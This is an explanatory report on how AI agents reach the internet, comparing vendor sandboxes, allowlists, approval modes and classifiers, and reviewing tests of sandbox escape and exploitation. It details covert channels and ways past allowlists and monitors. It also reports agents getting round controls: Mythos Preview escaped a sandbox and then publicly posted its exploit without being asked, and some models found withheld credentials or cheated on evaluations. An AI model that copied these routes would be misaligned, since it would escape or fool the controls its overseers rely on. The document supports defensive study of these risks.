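Willison (2023) noted in June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly said third-party plugins had not yet found a market. Willison used the browser and code interpreter every day but had found no third-party plugin worth keeping.

In November 2023 OpenAI let users build customised versions of ChatGPT with "actions", which called outside services in much the same way as plugins. It shut down plugins the following spring. Developers also added connectors, ready-made links to services such as Google Drive that a user authorises by logging in. The ban on submitting forms did not last. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could click and type in a web browser.

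OpenAI had predicted in its plugins announcement that open standards would emerge for connecting models to applications. Anthropic released the standard that caught on, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the next year. Under the protocol, a program called a server lists the tools it offers and carries out a model's requests to use them. Any compatible application can connect to the server. Anyone can write a server without permission from a model's developer, whereas OpenAI had invited its first plugin developers from a waiting list.

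## How current tools connect language models to the internet

By late 2026, a single product often connected a model to the internet by several routes, each with its own default and controls. A setting that blocks internet access for the commands an agent runs may still let it search the web, push code or send messages. Vendors also change their settings often and leave most of their guides undated, so any description of a default quickly becomes outdated.

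### Searching and fetching pages

When a model searches the web, the model provider's servers usually send the query. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* describes this arrangement for a version of Claude Desktop that uses models hosted by other companies. In that version, an operator who tightens the sandbox's allowlist restricts page fetching but not search.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a narrower form of search. By default, it searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains and doesn't load the live pages, according to OpenAI's undated guide *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection. Using the index also keeps the model from hiding a message in a page request, because no request reaches the site. The user can switch to live search, which is the default when Codex has full access to the computer.

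Fetching a particular page involves a request to the site. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool for this, and the newest version it lists dates from February 2026. Anthropic's servers make the request and return the text. A developer has to add the tool to an application, and can then restrict it to certain sites or cap the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default. The model can read pages this way but can't fill in forms.

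The main protection is that the model can fetch an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or an earlier search result. WebGPT had a similar restriction in 2021 and could only follow existing links. The rule is aimed at attacks in which someone uses hidden instructions to get the model to collect private data, encode it in an address on the attacker's server and fetch that address. Willison (2025) considered the ban on addresses composed by the model the most protective part of the policy. But many applications paste untrusted material into the user's message, and the tool accepts any address there.

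Anthropic acknowledges that some risk of leaks remains. One reason is that a choice between existing links also carries information. Suppose an attacker's page lists 1,024 links and numbers each one in hidden text. When the model follows a link, the attacker learns one number out of 1,024, which is ten bits. Two such choices allow 1,024² = 1,048,576 combinations, enough to convey a six-digit code. This is much slower than writing the data into an address, and the model still has to obey the hidden text, but it is the same kind of covert channel that Lampson described in 1973.

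### Running code and installing packages

Developers can also let a model run code on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, as it stood in September 2026, describes a container with no internet access, so the model can't download packages and has to work with the libraries Anthropic installed in advance. In 2023, OpenAI also ran ChatGPT's code interpreter without internet access.

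The fetch tool also rejects addresses output by this container, so the model can't bypass the address rule by having a program compose the address. However, newer versions of the code tool let a program in the container call other tools. The container stays offline, but the tools the developer has supplied then determine what the program can affect.

Programmers often need packages that aren't already installed, so the cloud version of Codex runs each task in two phases. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that setup scripts run first with full internet access, and the agent then runs with the internet off by default. A September 2026 Chinese edition, *智能体互联网访问*, gives the same default. Codex also deletes any configured passwords and keys from the environment before the agent starts.

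This arrangement protects well against the agent but less well against a malicious package. Many packages run their own code during installation, which in Codex is the only phase when both the internet and the user's secrets are available. The agent also can't install a package it later finds it needs unless the user has turned on internet access.

Anthropic keeps package registries available throughout a task in its cloud coding product, but installations fail if the user picks the offline setting.

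### Coding agents in the cloud

A cloud coding agent works on a copy of a project in a virtual machine or container that its vendor runs. Default internet access varies a good deal between vendors. Codex is offline by default while the agent works. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists four levels for Claude Code: no access, an allowlist named "Trusted" (the default), the user's own allowlist, and the whole internet. GitHub puts its Copilot agent behind a firewall with a recommended allowlist. Cursor gives its cloud agent internet access by default and lets it run every terminal command without approval. Cursor warns that attackers could trick the agent into uploading code to a malicious site.

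The company that runs the agent can also set the limits itself. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes automated workflows that can use Claude, Codex or Google's Gemini as the agent. All three sit behind the same firewall, which logs traffic and blocks any domain that the workflow's configuration doesn't allow. The choice of model makes little difference to what the firewall permits, apart from a short list of domains that each agent needs to log in and operate.

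In Claude Code, individual users can widen its internet access. An administrator can create a shared environment with a stricter allowlist, but members of the organisation can still pick their own, and Anthropic offers no allowlist that administrators can impose on everyone's environments.

The network level also doesn't control all network traffic. GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy, an intermediary server that passes requests on, and this proxy works at every level. An agent set to "None" can therefore still push code to GitHub. The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* adds that the agent can still connect to Anthropic's servers at this level, and that data may leave the virtual machine through that connection. Amazon's coding agent Kiro has a similar exception. Its strictest setting, which Kiro's *Internet Access* calls the most secure option, still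 lets the agent open and update pull requests (proposals to change a project's code).

Anthropic's proxy also protects credentials. The user's real GitHub token stays outside the virtual machine. The software inside has a limited substitute, which the proxy checks and exchanges for the real token. An agent or a malicious package therefore can't steal the real token and use it elsewhere, but it can still act in the user's name through the proxy. Anthropic limits those actions too. The agent can push only to its current branch, and its requests to GitHub's programming interface reach only the repositories (project folders) attached to the session.

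Other secrets have had weaker protection. A user can store a key as an environment variable, but any command the agent runs can read it. By September 2026 Anthropic had begun keeping the keys users add outside the sandbox on its Pro and Max plans, but not yet on Team and Enterprise.

### Coding agents on the user's own computer

An agent running on a user's computer starts with access to much more, including personal files, saved logins and the office network. Vendors limit this access with a sandbox and with rules about which commands need a person's approval.

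Codex, whose local version is open source, runs commands in a sandbox by default and asks the user when a command needs more access than the sandbox allows. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which blocks the network and lets commands write only to the current project. Within the project, Codex keeps the folder that holds the version history read-only.

Users can easily loosen these limits further than they intend. Turning on network access for commands lets those commands reach the whole internet. To limit them to an allowlist of domains, the user has to turn on a second feature. A single option, with the alias `--yolo`, removes both the sandbox and the approval requests.

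Claude Code relies more on approval. It has a sandbox for shell commands, but the user must turn it on, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, unless the user has set it to treat this as an error.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out Claude Code's approval rules as of September 2026. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, and in bypass mode it almost never asks. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews the riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Pro, Max and Team customers on 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers and those who pay through the API still started in manual mode.

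Auto mode allows much internet activity without human approval. The agent may make read-only web requests and install packages that the project already lists. It may also push to almost any branch of the repository it is working in and open a pull request that fits the user's instructions. The classifier blocks many other actions, including downloading a script and running it in one step, sending sensitive data to outside services, opening a tunnel to the public internet, and contributing to someone else's repository unless the user named it.

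The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the results that tools return. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't reach it directly, but it also has to evaluate actions without some of the facts behind them. The classifier also enforces limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but in a long session Claude Code shortens the conversation to save space and may drop the message that contained the limit. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

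OpenAI offers a similar reviewer as an option. It checks only requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as a request to leave the sandbox, so actions the sandbox permits run without review.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's network filters both have technical limits. The proxy in Claude Code's local sandbox doesn't decrypt traffic, so it allows or blocks connections by the site's name alone and can't tell a download from an upload. Anthropic also warns about domain fronting, in which a program names an allowed site in the unencrypted part of a connection and a different site in the encrypted part. OpenAI checks which network address a site's name leads to, but warns that this reduces the risk from hostile name servers without eliminating it.

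### Browsers and desktops

Some agents operate a web browser or the whole desktop, so they can use websites that offer no programming interface. When an agent works in a person's own browser, its requests come from that person's computer and carry the cookies that keep the person logged in. The agent looks much like the user to a website, and it can usually post, buy or delete whatever the user could.

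The September 2026 auto mode rules for Claude's Chrome extension block browser actions that could send page content, cookies or credentials to a different site, but allow visits to an address the user named. When Claude Code controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop, and the user approves each application separately. This approval is coarse, because a user who approves a mail program so that Claude Code can read mail also makes it possible for Claude Code to send mail.

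The sandbox for shell commands doesn't apply to the browser, so a user who turns it on and then lets the agent use the browser has restricted only one of the agent's two routes to the internet.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

How a Model Context Protocol connection affects the network depends on where the protocol's server runs. A server on the user's computer runs as an ordinary program, and Anthropic states that Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands doesn't confine it. Users can confine the server with separate software.

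Anthropic also offers connectors to remote services. In its cloud coding product, connector traffic passes through Anthropic's servers instead of the session's own network, so a connector works even if its address isn't on the allowlist. If a user enables an email connector that can send messages, an agent in an otherwise offline session can email strangers. The user chooses which connectors to enable, and each service treats the agent's requests as coming from the account the user connected.

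Whether a connector tool needs approval often depends on its label. Codex always requests approval before using a tool that its server labels as destructive. This helps when the server's author labels tools honestly, but a destructive tool without the label doesn't trigger the rule. Claude Code offers a stronger safeguard by letting organisations require approval for particular connector tools. Where that setting applies, it holds even in bypass mode.

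### The routes compared

The dates show when each setting was current. "Undated" means that the vendor's guide gives no date.

| Route | Machine that makes the request | Default network setting | Who can widen it | Credentials | Read or write | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search in Codex (undated) | OpenAI's servers | Stored index, no live pages | User | No user login needed | Read | None for each search |
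| Page fetching through Claude's programming interface (February 2026 version) | Anthropic's servers | Off until a developer adds it, then any site but only known addresses | Developer | No user login needed | Read | None built in |
| Hosted code execution for Claude (September 2026) | None, as the container is offline | No internet | Nobody, though a developer can add other tools | None needed | Files in the container | None built in |
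| Package installation in Codex cloud (September 2026) | OpenAI's container | Online during setup, offline afterwards | User | Secrets the user configured, during setup only | Mainly read | None for each package |
| Cloud coding agents (September 2026 for Codex and Claude Code, others undated) | Vendor's virtual machine or container | Codex offline, Claude Code and Copilot on an allowlist, Cursor online | User in Codex, Claude Code and Cursor | In Claude Code, the user's GitHub account through a proxy | Both | Depends on the mode in Claude Code, none for Cursor's commands |
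| Codex on the user's computer (undated) | User's computer | No network for commands | User, within any limits set by an organisation | Any that commands can find | Both, once online | To use the network or edit outside the project |
| Claude Code on the user's computer (September 2026) | User's computer | Open unless the user turns on the sandbox | User or organisation | Any that commands can find | Both | Most actions in manual mode, few in auto mode |
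| Claude in a browser or on the desktop (September 2026 for the browser, desktop undated) | User's computer | User's own connection | User | User's logged-in accounts | Both | For each application on the desktop; in the browser, auto mode uses the classifier |
| Connectors (September 2026 for Claude Code, Codex undated) | Anthropic's servers, or a server on the user's computer | Off until somebody adds one | User or organisation | Account the user connected | Depends on the tool | In Codex, for tools labelled destructive; in Claude Code, for tools the organisation selects |

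### An agent that can reach only two sites

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a sandbox whose allowlist contains only PyPI and GitHub. The agent has to fix a bug in one of the company's projects and open a pull request. An administrator might reasonably say this agent has no general internet access.

The agent can still read the work of millions of strangers on PyPI and GitHub, including documentation, bug reports and comments. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com permits access to everything on it, including what its users post. Hidden instructions can therefore reach the agent even if it never connects to an unlisted site.

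The allowlist stops some attacks. In OpenAI's example, an attacker writes a bug report asking the agent to run a script that sends details of the project's latest change to an outside server. The script would fail in this sandbox because that server isn't on the list. But the attacker could instead ask the agent to post the same information in a public comment, which the allowlist would let through.

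The agent can post that comment only if it has a credential that allows writing. GitHub lets anyone read public projects but requires an account to write. The same credential can let the agent push code, open pull requests and reply to people, and anything it posts in a public project is immediately visible to everyone. The agent would need a separate credential to publish a package on PyPI, but developers sometimes leave one in a project's files or settings.

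The agent's work can also affect machines that its allowlist doesn't cover. Many projects run automated jobs whenever somebody pushes code, and some start a job when a particular comment appears. These jobs test or deploy the software, often on machines with full internet access and their own credentials. Anthropic warns that a reply from Claude could trigger such a job. An agent that can't contact a server directly may therefore be able to reach it by writing code that another machine runs. Other people may also install a package that the agent has changed.

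An allowlist limits where an agent can send requests, but what those requests can do depends on the site. In the AI Security Institute's tests, much of the agents' misconduct took place on GitHub, so an allowlist that included GitHub would not have stopped that misconduct.

Other controls are better at making the agent read-only. Codex can limit web requests to the types used for reading, which blocks ordinary posts and uploads. A read-only GitHub credential is often better still, because GitHub enforces it and can check exactly which action the agent has requested. For an agent that has to write, Claude Code's limit of one branch per session is a useful compromise. It keeps the agent from overwriting the main version of a project, but the branch may still be public, and pushing to it may start an automated job.

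Real allowlists are usually much longer than two sites. OpenAI's preset for common dependencies has about 70 domains, including google.com. Anthropic's Trusted list covers every address that ends in amazonaws.com, a domain where anyone can rent space from Amazon for their own files and services. Code in the sandbox could therefore send data to a stranger through an allowed address, and a filter that checks only site names wouldn't detect it.

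Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Of the 39 papers that Rashidi reviewed, only one is mainly about outbound network control.

### How often people let agents act without approval

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allowed any command.

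The 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, since most requests are probably for harmless commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that they pay more attention to larger, less frequent decisions.

Anthropic tested how much attention people pay to permission requests with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. At one point the software replaced the text of a permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

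The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so 110 would have passed both checks. Adding a tired human reviewer to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89% to about 90%.

People may be more careful on their own computers, where a bad command could destroy their work, so the 13.6% figure may underestimate the rate in ordinary use. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because it fits the long-standing worry that people stop reading warnings that appear constantly, and an agent that works for hours produces many of them.

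Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because another model graded the harm. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such actions are overall.

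Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, since it was about to change the default and found that Team and Enterprise customers who used auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests. Even so, manual approval is hard to defend as a strong safeguard when so many people switch it off. The choice that products offer may be part of the problem. One study in Rashidi's review examined 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant interruptions.

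### The combinations that matter most

An agent that can only read may leak data. Write access also lets it change things that belong to other people, and a stored credential lets it do so in somebody's name. This risk is greatest for local agents, because credentials are often saved in files that the agent can read. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, allows it to read a project's file of keys and send each key to the service it belongs to. Programs under test normally do this, but it means the agent may use a key without asking anyone.

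Automatic approval removes a chance for a person to notice a mistake before the action happens. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. A user in bypass mode would have had to notice afterwards, when others might already have copied the report.

Long runs give an agent more opportunities to make such a mistake. If an agent keeps trying dangerous actions and the classifier misses each one independently at the experiment's rate of 11%, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is $1 - 0.89^n$, which is about 30% for three attempts and 90% for twenty. In practice, the classifier would probably give the same answer to similar attempts, and most agents will never make twenty. Still, a low miss rate on single actions is not enough for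 an agent that looks for another route after each refusal.

In interactive sessions, Anthropic's Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total. But many companies want agents that run unattended. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle developer, has research agents that work overnight and present finished code for review in the morning. When Claude Code runs non-interactively and can't ask a person, it refuses the blocked action and carries on with the task, so it can keep trying alternatives until the run ends.

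Operators can make unattended runs safer by limiting the agent's access. Anthropic recommends using bypass mode only in containers or virtual machines without internet access, where the effects of an agent's mistakes are mostly contained. If the agent needs the internet, the operator can withhold credentials that allow writing and have a person review the work and publish it. This delays publication, but the delay is usually small for overnight work.

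## Tests of the abilities that unauthorised access would require

An agent that looks for another route after each refusal gets online only if it can find and use one. Depending on the barriers, it may have to notice what its network allows, find a weakness in a barrier, find working credentials, open accounts, keep working for many hours, or pass information to other agents. Researchers have tested some of these abilities far more thoroughly than others.

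### Noticing what the network allows

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026) describes an experiment with the open-source agent OpenClaw. Staff placed the agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform and told it to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all outside connections and left only an internal relay to the language models the agent ran on.

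The agent worked out that it was at AISI, inferred an employee's full name and identified the cloud provider. It also obtained a list of more than a thousand model names and used it to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research. Staff tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. When staff added a relay to hide the institute's addresses, the agent bypassed it by connecting to outside services directly.

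The experiment used one agent on one platform and instructed it to explore, so it gives no success rate. But it shows that an agent doesn't have to rely on what its operator tells it about the network. Removing every clue may not help, because, as AISI noted, an unusually empty environment can itself make an agent suspect a test.

### Getting out of a container

Testing whether a model can escape requires a second barrier in case it succeeds. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests from the University of Oxford and AISI that first appeared in March 2026. The agent runs commands in a container, and the second barrier is a virtual machine around the container, with no known weaknesses. A file in the virtual machine but outside the container holds a hidden string. An agent that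 retrieves the string has left the container but is still confined to the virtual machine.

Each of the 18 tasks contains a known type of weakness in one of three layers:

- Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines.
- Eight concern the runtime, which starts containers and sets their permissions.
- Six concern the kernel, the core of the operating system, which a container shares with the machine it runs on.

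The tasks range from careless settings that an expert could exploit in under ten minutes to software flaws that would take an expert an hour or two. The researchers told each model that it was in a container and had to get out, but not which weakness was present. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

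In the first round, OpenAI's GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, although the paper later gives 56% for Opus 4.5. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B, escaped in 18% and 16% of attempts. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle of five difficulty levels, and no model succeeded at the two hardest. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

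Those results soon went out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Marchand and colleagues found that the model solved every task at least once, though it failed 14 times. If it made five attempts at each of the 18 tasks, its success rate was about 84%. It had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computing.

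In all 14 failures, the model's attack had damaged the sandbox and it had stopped responding. Crashes also accounted for 47% to 65% of the failures of three other new models. The researchers counted a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent from doing anything more. An operator who simply restarts a crashed sandbox would lose that protection.

The researchers also tested the models after telling them what the weakness was. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks, which means that much of the difficulty for that model lay in finding the weakness. It made little difference to GPT-5 once GPT-5 had a reasonable token budget.

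While the benchmark was in development, models also escaped in four ways that its designers had not planned. Two relied on default login details in the virtual machine software, and two on a different operating-system flaw from the intended one. The designers closed these routes, but had missed them at first even though they were careful and were building a test of escape.

SandboxEscapeBench doesn't test escape from a virtual machine, so its scores don't apply to sandboxes that use one as the outer layer. The researchers advise agent developers to treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default.

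### Turning a flaw into a working attack

Many software flaws only make a program crash, and turning one into an exploit that gives an attacker control takes further work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents can do that work. It contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent receives a description and an input that triggers it. The agent then has to run code it shouldn't be able to run, and prove it by retrieving a hidden string.

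The researchers gave each agent two hours per task and switched off the standard defences. An attack counted as a success only if it used the flaw the agent had been given, and a second AI system checked that it did. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Succeeded with the given flaw (of 898) | Retrieved the string through any flaw | Still succeeded with defences on |
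|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The best model failed to exploit more than four-fifths of the flaws, although some may be impossible to exploit. The standard defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's successful attacks and 82% of GPT-5.5's, but an agent trying to escape a restricted environment needs only one flaw that it can exploit.

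Kernel flaws are especially relevant to containers, because containers rely on the kernel for isolation. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 12, and no other model exploited more than one. With defences on, GPT-5.5 exploited eight and Mythos Preview exploited three.

Wang and colleagues tested the models through programmes for trusted researchers that switch off the developers' cyber classifiers. When they turned OpenAI's classifiers back on and used ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task, and in 88% of cases the classifiers blocked it before its first tool call. An ordinary customer's agent can therefore do less than the table suggests. But this protection lasts only while somebody keeps the classifiers running, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them. AISI found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro,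 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Scores on ExploitGym have risen since the original paper, which reported 17.5% for Mythos Preview. *GPT-6 Astra Security Implications* (Howroyd, 2026) gives 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The two results may have come from different time limits and settings.

### Weaknesses nobody planted

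A weakness chosen for a test may be easier to exploit than a real one. It is often well documented, the model's training data may have included a description of it, and the test reveals to the agent that there is something to find. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws when given their descriptions, but only 7% without them.

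Weaknesses in tests can also be harder to exploit than real ones, because a test may accept only one solution. ExploitGym's designers rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 attacks because they used a flaw other than the assigned one, though all 226 would matter to someone defending a real system. Sometimes a model had found a more useful flaw near the assigned one. More rarely, it abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for others.

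Irregular, the security firm that supplied the environment in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, runs FrontierCyber, a test suite with no planted weaknesses. Each challenge gives a model a security objective on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, and the model has to work out how to achieve it. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". During the tests, Astra also found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system.

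A real sandbox has also resisted a strong model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that outside testers found an early version very good at escaping sandboxes through known flaws and bad settings. In a harder test, with a properly configured sandbox and up-to-date software, the model found no new exploit. This is good evidence that basic maintenance works, at least against that model and within that test's limits. But even specialists often make configuration mistakes. When AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a staging copy of its own research platform, it found several real problems.

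The evidence on well-defended targets is harder to reconcile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the first OpenAI model to reach it. A model meets that level by either developing working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Yet Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

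Both findings could be right if "hardened" and "fully hardened" describe different standards, or if OpenAI's own tests gave the model better tools or more time. OpenAI's classification also allows for "the right tools and access", which an agent in a sandbox may not have. Sandbox designers would be safer assuming that up-to-date software still helps a great deal, but that they can no longer rely on it to contain an agent.

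### Finding credentials and opening accounts

Researchers usually test the search for credentials as part of a larger task, so they rarely score it separately. For example, the simulated company networks that outside testers used on Mythos Preview included reused credentials among their weaknesses. The two unplanned SandboxEscapeBench exits through default logins are more direct evidence, since nobody had asked the models to look for login details. During Anthropic's internal use, earlier versions of Mythos Preview also found working credentials that staff had deliberately withheld from them. These cases show that models can find credentials people have left accessible, but not how often they do so.

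Opening an online account may require a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity. In the GPT-4 replication test, researchers avoided this step by supplying the TaskRabbit account themselves. In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a broader set of tests that measures the abilities an AI system would need to replicate itself. It covers obtaining money and computing power, copying model weights, setting up on new machines and staying there.

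Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested on RepliBench, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble with the identity checks that some services require. Those models are now well over a year old, and later progress in breaking into systems is much better documented than progress in passing identity checks. An agent that finds someone else's credential may not need to open an account of its own.

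### Working for many hours

Getting from a sandbox to the internet can take many steps, and a mistake at any of them may end the attempt. AISI tests how well models handle such sequences with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the best single run reached step 22.

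A few weeks later, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish the whole range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the range, up from 14 in its earlier paper. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also finished the range in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

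Small gains in reliability make a large difference over so many steps. If each of 32 steps succeeded independently with probability $q$, the chance of finishing would be $q^{32}$. A 30% chance of finishing would require $q \approx 0.963$, and a 60% chance would require $q \approx 0.984$. In this simplified model, which ignores retries and differences in difficulty between steps, raising the success rate of each step by about two percentage points doubles the chance of completing the attack.

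AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI now has too few long tasks to tell at what length the best models would start to fail.

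A task that takes a person eight hours won't necessarily take a model eight hours. Mythos Preview's successful ExploitGym attacks took 55 minutes on average. The version of ExploitGym with a six-hour limit provides better evidence that Mythos Preview can make use of a longer run. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour, with roughly 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours.

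GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts.

Unlike a well-run company network, the AISI ranges have no defenders watching, and an agent is not penalised for setting off an alarm. Long attacks produce more activity for a defender to notice, so the completion rates probably overstate what a model could do against a monitored network. The rates apply more directly to a sandbox whose logs nobody reads until the run is over.

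### Passing information to other agents

There is very little controlled evidence on whether agents can help each other get past a barrier. The security company Hexnode notes that AISI found apparent collaboration between independent agents in its 2026 incident, but the behaviour was uninstructed and the incident was not designed as a test of this ability.

ExploitGym gives some idea of what agents could gain by sharing. Together, the models solved 239 tasks across all runs, including the six-hour ones, compared with 157 for the best single model in the standard two hours. The models worked separately, so the 239 is only what somebody would get by collecting their finished answers. Agents that exchanged partial results might solve more, or they might pass on each other's mistakes.

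### Ability and inclination

All these tests told the agent to attack or explore something. SandboxEscapeBench even told models that they were working with ethical security researchers and could do anything necessary to complete the challenge. The scores therefore estimate only one of the two quantities an operator needs:

$$P(\text{access}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

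An instructed test measures the second factor, how often an attempt succeeds. It doesn't measure how often a model would try to escape during ordinary work, which may be almost never. But if a model gets better at escaping, it has to try less often for the overall risk to stay the same. For example, if success per attempt rises from 50% to 84%, attempts would have to become about 40% rarer.

Refusals make it hard to separate ability from willingness, even when a test instructs the model to escape. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its SandboxEscapeBench attempts, far below the older GPT-5. It initially refused four of the 18 tasks, and in 92% of its failed runs it stopped using its tools before its token budget ran out, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but its reluctance could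 also explain part of the gap. If so, GPT-5.2 would score higher with a prompt that overcame its reluctance.

AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect a model's use of a route that the designers failed to close. The ability to find such a route is itself relevant to the risk of escape.

The scores also can't be combined into a single estimate of risk. Siddik points out that cyber benchmarks differ in their tasks, the software around the model and the criteria for success, and that they don't estimate the real-world risk of autonomous attacks.

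### The Mythos Preview sandbox test

One test reported in April 2026 included both instructed and uninstructed behaviour. According to Anthropic, a simulated user gave an early version of Mythos Preview access to a secured sandbox computer. The user told the model to try to escape and to find a way to message the researcher running the test.

The sandbox computer was supposed to reach only a few predetermined services. The model developed a multi-step exploit to gain broad internet access, then emailed the researcher, who had not expected to hear from it. The user had asked for both the escape and the email. Anthropic's description of the request doesn't mention broad internet access, but gaining it was a natural way to carry out the request.

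The model then posted details of its exploit on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public. Anthropic called this a "concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success". The posts were an unauthorised use of the internet, even though the user had asked the model to escape. They were also potentially harmful, because anyone who found them could have learned how to get past one of Anthropic's barriers.

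The test is stronger evidence of ability than a benchmark with planted weaknesses in one way, because the model got through a restriction that Anthropic meant to work. But it is a single reported success, so it doesn't show how often the model would succeed. It also doesn't contradict the finding that Mythos Preview could not break out of a patched and properly configured sandbox, since the two sandboxes may have differed, for example in how many services they could reach.

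The model did not show that it could reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal services. Anthropic also says that the version involved predated some of its most effective training against unwanted actions. That training was meant to make the model less likely to take actions such as publishing the exploit, and is no reason to think that later versions would be worse at escaping when told to.

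## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

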